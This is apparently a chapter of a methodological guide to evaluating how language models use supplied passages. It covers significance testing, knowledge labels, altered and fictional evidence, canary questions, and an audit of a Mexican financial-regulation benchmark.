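Comparing more models creates more chances for a false alarm. Ten models make 45 pairs, so with a threshold of 0.05, about two pairs on average would appear to differ even if all ten models were the same. Holm's correction addresses this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 45, the next smallest by 44 and so on, stopping at the first result that is not below 0.05.

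In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, applying Holm's correction across the 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, all between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but Chandrahas had only overall scores and couldn't run one. Still, a test with 200 questions is unlikely to be able to rank models this close.

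The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the tester ran, including any left out of the report. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives results corrected for all 40 of its tests, and separately for the 28 specified in writing before the main run.

When there are many comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. Zhang and Long used it with a limit of 10% on 83 tasks. They found that skills helped on 26 tasks and clearly did harm on none, although average scores fell on 17.

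### Why one closed-book run is a poor test of knowledge

If a tester labels every correct answer from one closed-book run "known", the lucky ones can later look like harm from the passage.

Suppose a model always answers 80 of 200 questions correctly, always misses another 60, and has a 50% chance of answering each of the remaining 60 correctly. One closed-book run should produce about 110 correct answers, including about 30 from the last group. If the tester repeats the run with the same prompt, about 15 of those 30 will now be wrong, a loss rate of 14% without any passage. If the second run had included an irrelevant passage that had no effect on the model, the same losses would have looked like harm caused by the passage.

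The model would also answer about 15 of the 90 "unknown" questions correctly on the second run, so overall accuracy would stay the same. Luck therefore doesn't bias the evidence gap, but it can inflate both the gain rate and the loss rate.

The retest in *Calculation and rejection*, where models had to reject flawed items and accept valid ones, contains an extreme case of verdicts changing between runs. In one group of 18 flawed items, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 on the first run and 8 on the second, but its verdict changed on seven items, four from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If the runs were treated as two conditions, the loss rate would be 44% (4 of the 9 items it first got right). This was the least stable of eight such comparisons, and four of the others had no changes.

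Zhang and Long measured the same effect on a larger scale. They selected the pairings in which an agent had passed at least 80% of its runs without the skill. On the runs used for the selection, skills seemed to lower the pass rate by 16.1 points. On runs set aside beforehand, the drop was 0.5 points, and the interval included zero. An agent with a 70% chance of passing will pass three runs in a row 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and its next runs can then only match that perfect record or fall below it.

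The pairings that had got worse with the skill dropped by an average of 56.2 points on the runs used to select them and by 9.9 points on the other runs, so some of the apparent harm was real. A tester can copy this method by using one set of closed-book runs to label the questions and a fresh set to compare with the grounded answers.

### Labelling questions with six answers

*HACK* reduces the effect of luck by screening each question with six answers, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5. It classes the answer as known if all six attempts are right and as unknown if all six are wrong.

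| Model | Question set | All six right | One to five right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

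The middle group is small, so for these models a single run would have mislabelled few questions through sampling luck. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the labels were also fairly stable across different temperatures, numbers of attempts, answer lengths and worked examples. Labels from any two settings matched on 92–94% of questions on average, but this fell to about 80% when the prompt had no worked examples.

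The wording of the prompt was a bigger source of error. When *HACK* retested the "known" questions with different prompts and no passage, 3–14% of the answers were wrong. Llama correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors. A change of prompt could account for all of model A's 3.5% loss rate, but model B's 25% is well above the 3–14% range.

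Raising the temperature can also expose weak knowledge. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) collected facts that five models had each answered correctly once at a temperature of 0, then asked for ten answers at each of several higher temperatures. Some of the smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy. The temperatures went up to 2, far higher than most people would use, so these losses overstate the problem in an ordinary test.

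Requiring six correct answers out of six is strict. A question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right will pass only one time in 64, which removes nearly all the lucky answers. But a question with a 90% chance will pass only 53% of the time, so the "known" group leaves out many facts that the model usually gets right. Recording the number of correct answers, from zero to six, preserves this information. The underlying success rate seems stable enough to be worth estimating. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that when one model attempted the same problems in five separate sessions, its success rate on each problem varied little more than would be expected by chance.

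The "unknown" label needs more caution, because a model may hold a fact that it can't produce in six attempts. *HACK* tested its labels by steering the models' internal activations towards true answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13–21% of the errors on "known" questions and 5–7% of those on "unknown" ones. The labels therefore reflect a real difference, but some of the "unknown" facts were probably in the weights.

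### The same table for hallucination rate

The four-cell table counts "I don't know" as wrong, so it can't show whether evidence reduces false answers. The table below separates abstentions from wrong answers in the hypothetical results for models A and B. Each row is a closed-book result, and the columns show how the model did on the same questions when given the evidence.

| Closed-book result | A: correct | A: wrong | A: abstained | B: correct | B: wrong | B: abstained |
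|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 110 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong | 28 | 4 | 4 | 78 | 36 | 6 |
| Abstained | 42 | 1 | 7 | 24 | 9 | 7 |
| Total with evidence | 180 | 8 | 12 | 132 | 54 | 14 |

If the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly, it falls from 18% to 4% for model A and from 60% to 27% for model B. Model A's accuracy rises by 33 points, but its hallucination rate falls by only 14 points, because most of its new correct answers replace abstentions.

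The earlier formula has a counterpart here. Let h be the closed-book hallucination rate, r the share of wrong answers that are no longer wrong with the evidence, and m the share of the other questions that become wrong. The fall in the hallucination rate is:

fall = hr − (1 − h)m

For model A, r is 89% (32 of 36) and m is 2.4% (4 of 164). For model B, r is 70% (84 of 120) and m is 22.5% (18 of 80). Model B again shows the larger improvement but is worse on both rates.

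Nine of model B's 18 new errors were on questions where it had abstained closed-book. The four-cell table counts these nine as "wrong in both", which hides the fact that the passage led the model to give a false answer where it had previously said "I don't know".

Published hallucination rates sometimes include abstentions as well as false answers. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that separates errors of memory, reasoning and instruction-following, defines the hallucination rate as 100% minus the score. *HACK* likewise counts any answer that differs from the reference as a hallucination. By that rule, model A's closed-book rate would be 43% instead of 18%, because 50 abstentions would count as false answers.

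## Checking that the answer came from the passage

In the previous section's invented example, model A answered 110 questions correctly both with and without the passages. Its grounded answers to those questions could have come from the passages or from memory. Marking whether the passage supports each answer can't show which, because a remembered answer can also match the passage.

A model that mostly ignores the passage and answers from its training data could do well on questions about Wikipedia articles but badly on questions about unfamiliar documents, such as a company's new price list.

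To check whether an answer came from the passage, the tester has to edit the passage so that the model can't get the same answer from both the passage and memory. The tester can change the answer in the passage, give the people and places in it invented names, or remove the answer altogether.

### Changing the answer in the passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about whom the US fought in World War I. The original passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany".

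Their method, called entity substitution, has four steps:

1. Choose questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. Keep the ones that the model answers correctly with the original passage.
3. Replace every mention of the answer with another of the same type, taken at random from the answers to other questions.
4. Ask again, and count how often the model gives the old answer, the new answer or something else.

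The result is altered evidence, a passage that supports a different answer from the one the model remembers. The memorisation ratio summarises the replies:

memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

Suppose a model gives the new answer to 70 of 100 altered questions, the old answer to 20 and something else to 10. Its ratio is 20/90, or 22%. This excludes the ten other replies, which may include abstentions, garbled names and remarks that the passage looks wrong. A model with 7 new answers, 2 old ones and 91 others would also score 22%, so the results should include all three counts.

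Longpre and colleagues tested versions of T5 that they had trained to answer questions from passages. After training on Natural Questions, the model gave the old answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the question set, and rarely gave the new one more than half the time. After training on NewsQA, a collection of questions about news stories, it gave the old answer up to 75% of the time. The model gave old answers most often on questions it had seen in training or similar ones. The share of old answers also rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion.

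A low ratio can be misleading because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the old answer and so could not have given it from memory. The second step above doesn't rule this out, because a model can answer correctly with the original passage just by reading it. To test memory against the passage, it is better to keep only questions that the model also answers correctly closed-book, preferably in several attempts.

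### Making the edit convincing

After a name is swapped, the rest of the passage can still point to the old answer. For example, the sentence about Taiwan still gives the date the US declared war on Germany. People looking for the answer in such passages chose the substituted one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the right answer in the original passages.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), which used the same kind of substitution on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, notes that edited evidence may still imply the old answer. A model can therefore give the old answer after reading a badly edited passage carefully. The study also accepted alternative names for the old answer but not for the new one. A tester should accept them for both, because otherwise the results will overstate how much the model relies on memory.

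A language model can edit the passage more smoothly than a find-and-replace program, which may leave mismatched pronouns and nicknames behind. In *ReEval*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT invent a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite the passage to fit. They made 3,539 altered examples from Natural Questions, using only questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly with the original passage. According to an entailment checker, GPT-4 gave the new answer 81.3% of the time, ChatGPT 77.3% and the small model Alpaca-7B 56.7%.

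People judged that 90.8% of a sample of 500 altered passages supported the new answer. Passages that didn't support it could therefore account for about half of GPT-4's failures. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the new answer 84.0% of the time when ChatGPT had edited the passages, but 73.8% when Alpaca-7B had. The lower score may partly reflect faulty edits rather than harder passages, because Yu and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B sometimes proposed invalid answers or failed to replace every mention of the old one.

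They also tried a method that avoids false passages. They took questions that ChatGPT could answer only with the passage, kept the supporting sentence and surrounded it with related material from Wikipedia. GPT-4 answered 68.4% of these questions correctly, with a question counted as correct only if GPT-4 got it right with two different sets of added material. Choosing questions this way ensures that ChatGPT needs the passage, but another model may already know the answers.

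Models are more likely to give a false answer when the passage supporting it is fluent. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a coherent false passage of about 120 tokens. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models tested, by 0.01 to 0.57, with a median of 0.19. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* uses fluency to explain why early studies disagreed. Models often did not follow passages with crude substitutions, but in a later study they followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time.

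When one false sentence came before the question, the strongest models in that paper's own test almost always gave the false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the model answered from memory before seeing the false sentence, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each condition.

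### How the task changes the result

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied both the task and how believable the contradiction was. From questions on which sources disagree, they kept those where the model being tested consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then prepared passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, one real passage dates the US Navy's first use of the Whitehead torpedo to 1892, another real passage dates it to 1894, and an implausible one dates it to 1752.

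The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are accuracy for the tasks that use only the passage or only memory, and F1 for the others.

| Task | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Ignore the passage and answer from memory | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
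| Combine the passage with memory and give both answers | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Read two passages and give both answers | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

Contradictions between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence, but did much more harm when it had to choose an answer, whichever source it was supposed to use. The model drew on its memory when it should have used the passage, and vice versa.

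OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same trouble. When it had to ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with the model, 33.7% if the passage plausibly contradicted the model, and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. When it had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with the model.

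Adding an explanation to a plausible contradiction made the passage more influential. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the model was told to use only the passage, and lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the model was told to use only memory. The same text can therefore make a model look more faithful to the passage or less accurate from memory, depending on the instruction.

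One part of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. In the main results, Mistral-7B's passage-only accuracy fell from 65.3% to 28.5% when a plausible passage contradicted its memory. In a further experiment on the wording of the instructions, it rose from 44.8% to 57.5% under the same change when the wording was neutral. Sun and colleagues say the relative pattern held, but it did so for the memory-only task and not for the passage-only task.

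The scores also can't be used to rank the models, because each model had its own set of questions, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2. The plausible contradictions come from real sources, so the model's remembered answer may sometimes be the wrong one.

### When rejecting the passage is the right thing to do

It is sensible for a model to reject a passage's claim that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Many users would want it to ignore such a passage, especially one about medicine. The model's remembered answer is therefore an error only if the instruction makes the passage the authority.

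| Instruction | Model answers "Germany" | Model answers "Taiwan" |
|---|---|---|
| According to the passage, whom did the US fight? | Error | Correct |
| Ignore the passage and use your own knowledge | Correct | Error |
| Use the passage if it helps | True but unsupported | Supported but false |

With the last instruction, neither answer clearly violates the prompt. That wording suits the main comparison, but tests with altered passages need wording that explicitly mentions the passage. The tester should also run the original passages with the new wording, so that both sets have the same instructions.

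Models do respond to the instruction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, five models followed the false statement nearly every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to between 6% and 71% across the models. The model at 71% still usually repeated a false statement that it had been told to disregard.

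Some replies give both the passage's answer and the old one, such as "The passage says Taiwan, but the US actually fought Germany". If the instruction was to report what the passage says, this is a supported answer with a correction added. It should have its own label, because a program that searches for "Germany" would count it as an old answer.

Judges can also rely on their own knowledge when the evidence has been altered. On 50 of the answers from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators less than the annotators agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 against 0.90). One passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home, but recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong, although the reference answer was only that home treatment is possible.

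The effect can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote short texts from true and false data about Czech and Slovak subjects. Kimi K3, the judge whose ratings agreed best with people's, rated the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those based on true data. The difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's ratings was three to four times as large. For short answers, the tester can avoid the problem by matching the text against the old and new answers. If a judge is necessary, the tester should check its marks on the altered questions by hand, even if the judge has done well on the unaltered ones.

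### Replacing real names with invented ones

Another approach is to use unfamiliar facts instead of false ones, as Roig did with invented people and companies. The model then has no answer from its training that could override the passage.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, built two matching collections of documents, one about real people, places and organisations and one about fictional ones. The process has four steps:

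1. A program takes a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. A language model invents a new name for each named person, place or thing. Vancouver becomes Metronis, and George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, becomes Altheon Metronis. A program shifts all the dates by the same amount, so that parents are still older than their children.
3. A language model writes documents from the renamed facts and tags each name with a code.
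4. A language model uses the codes to put the real names back, which produces the second collection.

Writing the fictional documents first stops the model from adding things it remembers about the real subjects. As a further check, Gu and colleagues told a model that each fictional page described something real under a false name. They dropped any page whose real subject the model could guess. Two researchers then checked 798 facts against the documents and found no contradictions.

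Each collection has 6,290 documents. The collections share 1,200 pairs of questions, and answering each question requires facts from two to four documents. For example, one question asks who the city where Ryan Reynolds was born is named after, and its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan.

Gu and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and two versions of Kimi K2. The appendix gives exact F1 scores on question answering for four of them. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. In the grounded condition, each model received the gold documents and enough distractors to bring the total to ten.

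| Model | Closed-book, real | Closed-book, fictional | Grounded, real | Grounded, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 | 80.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.1 | 1.6 | 66.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21.6 | 1.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 |

In the closed-book setting, the models scored between 15.5 and 21.4 points higher with real names than with fictional ones. Their scores with fictional names were close to zero, which confirms that the renaming removed almost everything they could use. GPT-5-mini's grounded score of 90.1 in the fictional world must therefore come almost entirely from the documents.

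When given the documents, all four models scored higher on the fictional questions than on the real ones. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference could be chance, but for each of the other three models, the 95% confidence intervals for the two sets of questions don't overlap. Gu and colleagues suggest that what the models remembered about the real subjects interfered with their use of the text. Marking could also explain part of the difference, if models sometimes called a real person or place by a familiar name that didn't match the reference answer.

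The models' advantage on fictional questions disappeared when they had to rely on search. With one round of retrieval, GPT-5-mini scored 49.8 on the real questions and 24.4 on the fictional ones. The search found a smaller share of the relevant documents in the fictional collection (45.0% against 56.1%), and the model couldn't fill the gaps from memory. A search-based test that used only real names would have hidden much of this weakness.

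Fictional subjects can be harder even when the model has the document. *MemoReason* (2026) also gave models matching factual and fictitious documents. All nine models did worse with the fictitious version on questions that required extracting an answer, six of them significantly. The drop suggests that familiarity helped with the factual questions, but it doesn't prove that the models copied answers from memory. The two studies used different documents and questions, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

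The main limitation of invented names is that they give a model nothing relevant to recall. A model that answers from the passage when it is about Metronis may still rely on memory when it is about Vancouver. Renaming can also fail to hide an identity. Common nouns keep their real names, so a page about einsteinium would reveal who a renamed Einstein was, and Gu and colleagues had to remove such pages. Once a fictional collection is public, later models may learn it, but the program can generate a new one, and the first cost $372 in model fees.

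Instead of changing the documents, researchers can also test models trained to hold few facts, which a later section covers.

### Removing the answer

If the passage doesn't contain the answer and the model gives one anyway, it must have used its memory or guessed. Questions whose answers aren't in the passage have the evidence status "absent", and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls them knowledge-gap canaries.

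Researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions, then found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer to their question. They kept those 18 questions as canaries. They loaded all 1,000 documents into three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's files, and asked each question three times. Any answer to a canary counted as a violation, even if it was correct.

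| Product | Model | Accuracy on all questions | Canary answers out of 54 | Violation rate (95% interval) | Correct canary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 9 | 16.7% (9.0–28.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 12 | 22.2% (13.2–34.9%) | 6 |
| Google Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 53 | 98.1% (90.2–99.7%) | 33 |

The Gemini product had the highest accuracy and by far the highest violation rate. The two are connected because its 33 correct canary answers counted towards accuracy, making up nearly half of its two-point lead over OpenAI's product. The other 20 of its 53 canary answers (38%) were false, compared with about 3% of all its answers. The share of false answers would probably be higher with a private document, because the model could rarely answer correctly from memory.

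The three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product didn't rank first on accuracy or on their main score, which penalises wrong answers. The OpenAI and Gemini products also received a prompt with instructions to use the documents and on how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's product did not. This difference can't explain why Gemini answered so many canaries, because its prompt included how to decline.

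The two more cautious products differ by only one canary, three against four, so the test can't rank them. The intervals are also too narrow because they count repeated attempts as separate questions. With three violations in 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's interval would run from about 6% to 39%, still far below Gemini's rate.

It is also unclear how thoroughly Do Rosario and colleagues checked that the answers were absent. They say they checked every question against the whole collection, but they report only whether the document collected for that question contained the answer. One of the other 999 documents might have contained it. This is easier to rule out in a gold-evidence test, because the model sees only one passage.

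The tester can make canaries on purpose by removing the answer from gold passages, as in the extra arm described earlier, and can easily make more than 18. Correct and wrong answers are worth counting separately, because correct ones mostly show that the model learned the fact in training, while wrong ones show that it will make up an answer when neither the passage nor its training supplies one. If the prompt allows the model to use its own knowledge, a correct answer isn't a violation.

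Canaries can't show where an answer came from when the passage contains it. A model might decline every canary because the fact is missing from the passage, but still answer the other questions from memory after checking that the passage matches.

### Estimating the mix in longer answers

A long answer can draw on both the passage and the model's memory. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much comes from each when the two agree. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into sentences that each state one fact. They then gave nine models between 2 and 50 of these sentences about a topic and asked, "With this information, tell me about" the topic. An entailment checker tested whether each statement in the reply followed from the supplied sentences. Statements that did were counted as contextual knowledge,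 and the rest as parametric knowledge.

With ten sentences of context, an average of 56% of statements followed from the context. That share levelled off at 67% with 30 or more sentences. With 50 sentences, the share was 72% for Claude 3 Opus, 67% for GPT-4o and 49% for Microsoft's small Phi-3. Tao and colleagues summarise this as about 70% from context and 30% from memory.

The method can't cleanly separate what the models took from the context from what they remembered. The study used Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and their answers overlapped heavily with the articles even when they were given no context. A statement that matches the context may therefore have come from memory, so the 70% is closer to an upper limit on what the models took from the context. The other 30% is firmer evidence, because material that doesn't follow from the context must have come from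 somewhere else, unless the checker made a mistake.

The proportions also depend on the prompt. Tao and colleagues changed the request to "Using the provided context only" on 20 of the topics, and the models added very little of their own. The 30% is therefore partly due to the original request, which was open-ended. A question with a one-word answer leaves much less room for additions, so the figure doesn't apply to the short answers in a typical two-condition test.

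### Which check fits which claim

| Claim about the model | Suitable check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer from documents about unfamiliar subjects | Invented names | High grounded scores where closed-book scores are near zero |
| It follows the passage even when it remembers something else | Altered evidence, with an instruction to report what the passage says | Mostly new answers on questions it got right closed-book |
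| It can set aside a false passage | Altered evidence, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | Mostly old answers on the same questions |
| It admits when the passage lacks the answer | Canary questions, with an instruction to use only the passage | Few answers of any kind |
| It adds little of its own to long answers | Checking each statement against the passage | Few unsupported statements |

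None of these checks can prove that a particular answer came from the passage. Altering the passage comes closest. If a model answers "Germany" with the original passage and "Taiwan" with the altered one, and gives the same answers on repeated runs, the edit must have changed its answer. But the original answer may still have come from memory, since the passage and the model's memory agreed. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares models' internal activity on documents from their training data and on documents held out from it. It reports that this comparison can reveal average differences between the two groups, but not whether any single answer came from the text or from memory.

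For most two-condition tests, altered evidence is the best check to add first, because it uses the existing questions and can target those the model already answers correctly without the passage. For model A, the tester would alter the passages for the 110 questions it got right in both conditions and ask what each passage says. If model A gave the new answer to 100 of them, the tester could reasonably conclude that it usually follows the passage when asked to, even when it would give a different answer from memory.

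## A complete run on eleven models

MexRegQA, the test on Mexican financial regulation used in several earlier examples, combines most of these steps. Hu and colleagues ran the models in July and August 2026 and released the current version of their paper in October. They checked the evidence, asked the same questions with and without it, and compared the results question by question. They did not alter any passages. Their two conditions also used different instructions, which complicates the comparison.

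### Questions and passages

The test has 192 questions in Mexican Spanish about facts such as a legal deadline, a monetary threshold or the institution responsible for a task. Ten concern foreign or international rules, such as the US thresholds for reporting cash transactions. Hu and colleagues dropped one question because of a fault in their document collection, which left 191.

For each question, a search program went through about 64,000 pieces of official text and returned up to three that were similar enough to the question. It found something for 135 questions and nothing for the other 56. Hu and colleagues saved the results so that every model would get the same text. The median question came with about 5,600 characters, or roughly two pages.

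Similarity was a poor guide to whether a passage contained the answer. In earlier work on the same system, one change to the search increased the number of questions for which it found a passage from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose passage contained the answer changed by only one.

### What the audit found

Before the audit, the results looked like an ordinary ranking, with models a few points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, the two models whose failures the audit examined, each answered about 86% of the 135 questions correctly. AI agents then read the passages and labelled the evidence as full for 98 questions, partial for 13 and absent for 22. They set aside the other two questions as badly constructed. The partial and absent groups make up the 35 questions (26%) with insufficient evidence mentioned earlier.

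Both models had failed 16 of the questions, and the agents attributed all 16 failures to faults in the test. For 13 of the questions, the passages didn't contain the answer. One had an outdated reference answer, which Hu and colleagues corrected, and the other two were the badly constructed ones.

Missing evidence didn't always lower the scores. On nine questions where the supplied text lacked the evidence, at least one model answered correctly from memory, usually noting that the fact came from outside the text. A "grounded accuracy" score would have counted those answers as if they came from the passages.

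### Results with and without the evidence

Eleven models answered the 98 questions that had full evidence, and ten also answered the same questions closed-book. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b) graded each reply against the reference answer by majority vote.

Using reference answers was a good choice. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar comparison that scored answers only against the passages. Qwen2.5 scored 0.657 closed-book and 0.668 with the passages, although its closed-book answers misstated legal obligations and left out binding conditions. Vague answers can score well this way because they rarely contradict a passage, and some sentence in the passage usually supports them.

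The table gives the MexRegQA results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Correct closed-book | Correct with evidence | Evidence gap | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 of 98 | 95 of 98 | 80.6 points | 79 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 77.6 points | 76 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 75.5 points | 74 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 28 of 98 | 97 of 98 | 70.4 points | 69 | 0 |
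| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 66.3 points | 65 | 0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36 of 98 | 98 of 98 | 63.3 points | 62 | 0 |

The other four models fall within the same ranges. No model answered more than 37% of these questions correctly without the evidence, so memory can't explain the high scores with it. The gain rates are also very high. Qwen3.6-27B corrected all 74 of its closed-book misses, and even gpt-oss-120b corrected 79 of 82 (96%). Although gpt-oss-120b made the most errors with the evidence, it has the largest evidence gap because it answered the fewest questions correctly without the evidence.

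None of the ten models answered a question correctly closed-book and then incorrectly with the evidence, so every loss rate is zero. However, the models gave only six wrong answers with the evidence, three of them from gpt-oss-120b, and only those six could have been losses. If the six errors had fallen on questions at random, there would still be about a one in five chance that the models had also missed all six closed-book. The lack of losses therefore adds little to the main finding that the models made very few errors with the evidence.

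The scores with evidence are too close to rank the models. Seven of the eleven answered every question correctly, and a model would have had to miss six for McNemar's test to distinguish it from a perfect one. The models may still differ in how well they read, because a test with 98 easy questions can fail to detect small differences. The results seem repeatable. When Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B and their weakest model three times each, neither model's verdict changed on any of the 98 questions.

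### Where the models differed

The models differed much more on the 56 questions for which the search had found nothing. The table compares six models on three sets of questions, using only scores from the prompt that required an answer. Most of the totals for the 135 questions are calculated from the study's paired comparisons.

| Model | 135 questions with any passage | 98 questions with full evidence | 56 questions with no passage |
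|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94.1% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 87.4% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 100% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85.9% | 100% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.0% | 96.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 80.7% | 99.0% | 58.9% |

The group of 56 included all ten foreign and international questions, but they don't explain the spread in scores. On the 46 Mexican questions alone, Claude Fable 5 answered 87% correctly and gpt-oss-120b answered 24% correctly.

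Differences in memory also affected the ranking on the 135 questions. Before the audit, Claude Fable 5 was significantly ahead of each of the other ten models, but on the 98 questions with full evidence it was not significantly ahead of any. Its advantage had come from the 37 questions that the audit removed, of which it answered 29 correctly, compared with 18 for Qwen3.6-27B. Its original lead was probably due to greater knowledge of regulation, though readers could have mistaken it for greater skill at using documents.

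Four other comparisons lost significance, bringing the total to 14 of the 55 possible pairs. Hu and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the original differences may have been due to chance.

Claude Fable 5 has no matching closed-book result because of its cost. In a separate agent program, Claude Fable 5 answered 65 of the 98 questions closed-book and Claude Opus 5 answered 54. The program may have affected these scores, but they suggest the evidence gap is considerably smaller for models that know more. If Claude Fable 5's score is about right, its gap would be 34 points, roughly half that of the models in the first table.

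### Answers when the evidence fell short

An AI system also sorted the replies of nine models to the 35 questions with partial or absent evidence. It produced 314 labels.

| Type of reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Claimed support that the passage didn't give | 38% |
| Correct from memory | 29% |
| Wrong from memory | 25% |
| Abstained | 9% |

The first type may be the most dangerous for a compliance officer, because the answer appears to have an official source. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the fewest such replies (7, against an average of 13 per model). The low abstention rate is less informative, because the prompt required an answer every time. Llama-4-Maverick abstained most often, accounting for 12 of the roughly 28 abstentions.

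No person has checked these labels, and some replies are hard to classify. For example, a model that repeats an interest rate from a notice with the wrong date has copied the passage faithfully but also implied that the passage answers the question.

The published totals imply that Qwen3.6-27B correctly answered 12 of the 13 questions with partial evidence, gpt-oss-120b 10 and Llama-4-Maverick 7. Qwen3.6-27B's score is also puzzling because the model recalled regulation fairly poorly, which should have made it hard to fill in the missing facts. The judges may have accepted incomplete answers, or the agents may have been too strict about what counted as full evidence.

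### Whether the audit produced the perfect scores

The agents labelling the evidence could see the two models' answers and marks, and they examined the 16 shared failures more closely than the rest. If a wrong answer made an agent more likely to label the evidence as absent, the audit would have removed difficult questions along with faulty ones.

After the outdated reference answer was corrected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B had missed 23 of the 135 questions between them. The audit removed 37 questions, including all 23 of these. This guaranteed both models perfect scores on the remaining 98, whether or not the labels are right.

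We would expect this pattern if the models failed because the evidence was missing, but also if the agents had used the failures as a guide to which questions to remove. Some facts favour the labels. The agents had to quote the passage for every fact they said it supported, and they removed 14 questions that both models had answered correctly. The other nine models, most of which ran only after the audit, made just six errors on the 98 questions. But models tend to struggle with the same questions, so removing those that two models failed would probably have raised the other models' scores.

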